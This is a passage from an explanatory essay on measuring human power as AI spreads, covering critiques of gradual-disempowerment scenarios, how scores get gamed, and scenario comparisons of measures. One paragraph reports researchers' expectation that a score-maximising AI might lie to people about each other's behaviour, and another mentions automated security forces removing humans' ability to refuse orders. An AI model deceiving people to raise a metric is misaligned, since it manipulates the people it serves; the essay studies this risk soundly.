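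Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that a decline would follow a single gradual path. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, and little resistance from people. Yet the Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws, labour protections and politics, so Jedlička expects reversals, sudden shifts and different paths in different places, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a loss that is "global and permanent".

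Jedlička's examples are better evidence that people resist than that they succeed, and he grants that the early machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt. They argue that human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that an automated security force could remove this check. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it.

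If he is right about the pattern, a world average would be misleading. Suppose three countries start with 3 bits each. After ten years, two have fallen to 1 bit, and after twenty, one of those has recovered. The average falls from 3 to 1.67 and then rises to 2.33, even though one country remains at 1 bit. A dip may be temporary, and one country's recovery wouldn't prove that the others could recover. Counting protests wouldn't show whether people had lost control for good either, because people may stay quiet when they are content or when resistance has become hopeless.

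### When the score becomes a target

Publishing a score can change what it measures. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. If people were told that human power had collapsed, they might likewise conclude that resistance was useless, or they might resist enough to prove the claim wrong.

Officials whom the public judges by the score also have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which is to choose a convenient goal family. A government could abolish three yes-or-no votes and add three yes-or-no settings to its tax website. If each goal is a combination of choices and all goals count equally, the settings add exactly as many bits to the score as abolishing the votes removes. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" but inaccurate goal sets and models of the world, and they single out the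 model of human behaviour as a likely place for wishful thinking. In the benefits agency example, only half of the people who wanted to appeal filed properly. If the agency assumed they all would, it could raise its estimate of how often people correct a wrong refusal from 0.70 to 0.86.

An AI system that pursued the score directly could distort it in other ways. Heitzig and Potham expect that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, in situations where true beliefs would make them less successful. For example, if two people each expected the other to hold back, the system might falsely tell each of them that the other had already contributed. Both might then contribute and attain more, but only because they had been deceived. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising gaps between belief and fact. They would also have the system maximise the score only loosely,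 because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

Companies may be tempted to use user approval as a substitute target, since they already collect data on it. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, a program that scores an assistant's answers for use in training, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and picked the ones the model scored highest. This didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. The prompts weren't typical of real use, but the result suggests that training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless doesn't reliably protect its users' power.

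The best defence against gaming is to have someone other than the scored institution choose the goals, and to fix them before collecting the data. Auditors could also keep some test cases secret and replace them each time, but this makes it harder to compare one year with another. A reasonable compromise would be to keep one set of cases public and unchanged, and another secret and changing. If the score on the public set rose while the score on the secret set fell, somebody would probably be gaming the public set.

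### Which measures would register a loss?

The following scenarios show what each kind of measure can detect:

- Obedient automation: an AI system takes over three services whose management people decide by vote. It always obeys, but it could refuse.
- No appeal: an AI system decides benefit claims. It used to refuse 10 per cent of valid claims, and a human panel reversed 7 in 10 of those refusals. The government abolishes the panel, but the system now refuses only 3 per cent, so 97 per cent of valid claims still succeed.
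- Shaped wishes: advice from AI assistants leads residents to stop wanting a new council, while the voting rules stay the same.
- Shrinking share: people go from settling three matters out of three to settling four out of ten.

| Measure | Obedient automation | No appeal | Shaped wishes | Shrinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes anyone can reach | No change | No change | No change | Gain |
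| Outcomes people can force | Loss | Loss | No change | Gain |
| Empowerment | No change | Loss, if measured after a refusal | No change | Gain |
| Power over possible goals | No change | Loss, if measured after a refusal | No change | Gain, or a loss if AI decisions are unpredictable |
| Voting-power indices | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Share of matters people steer | No change | Loss, if measured after a refusal | No change | Loss |
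| Share of work and decisions left to people | Loss | Loss | No change | Loss |
| Satisfaction surveys | No change | No change | Gain | Unclear |
| Ratings of AI conversations | No change | No change | Possible loss | No change |

In the second scenario, the result depends on when we measure. Before she applies, a claimant with a valid claim can get the payment with probability 0.97 or be certain of not getting it, so her individual power is 0.96 bits both before and after the reform. Once the system has wrongly refused her, the reform reduces her power from 0.58 bits to 0 and her empowerment from 0.50 bits to 0. Only 3 claimants in 100 now reach that point, so an average over all claimants would almost hide the loss. The forceable score reflects the loss because claimants and the panel could together override the system before the reform.

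The share of work and decisions left to people falls in three of the four scenarios, and no other measure falls in as many. But it also falls when people delegate without losing power, so a fall is only a reason to investigate. No measure based on attainable outcomes can detect whether people's wishes have been shaped. Covering all four scenarios would take at least a count of the outcomes people can force, the share of matters they steer, and some check on how they form their wishes. In the last scenario, the count would rise while the share fell, and the analyst would have to report both.

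### Series that already exist

None of the papers that propose the scores in bits reports one for a real population at two dates. Longer records exist for proxies such as workers' share of the United States' national product, which Kulveit and colleagues note has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. In that time, American women won the vote nationwide, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 enabled many Black southerners to exercise their right to vote. Because the share barely changed while these groups gained power, a stable share is weak evidence that people's power has stayed the same.

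The conversation ratings from Sharma and colleagues bear more directly on AI and show a rise, but they cover only about a year. The proportion of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment stayed below 10 per cent throughout. Signs of actual disempowerment became more common in the summer of 2025, then less common by the end of the year.

Voting power is easier to follow over time because analysts can calculate it from the rules. In the Council of the European Economic Community, 14 of the 64 possible combinations of members could pass a Commission proposal under the original Treaty of Rome, so the Council's power to act was 21.9 per cent by Coleman's measure. It fell to 14.6 per cent after Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and to 13.7 per cent after Greece joined in 1981.

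The European Community's 1973 enlargement cut Luxembourg's share of the votes in the Council of Ministers from 5.9 to 3.4 per cent, but its Penrose–Banzhaf index rose from zero to about 0.02 because its vote could now decide some results. These figures depend only on the voting rules, so they would be the same if every minister voted as an AI system advised.
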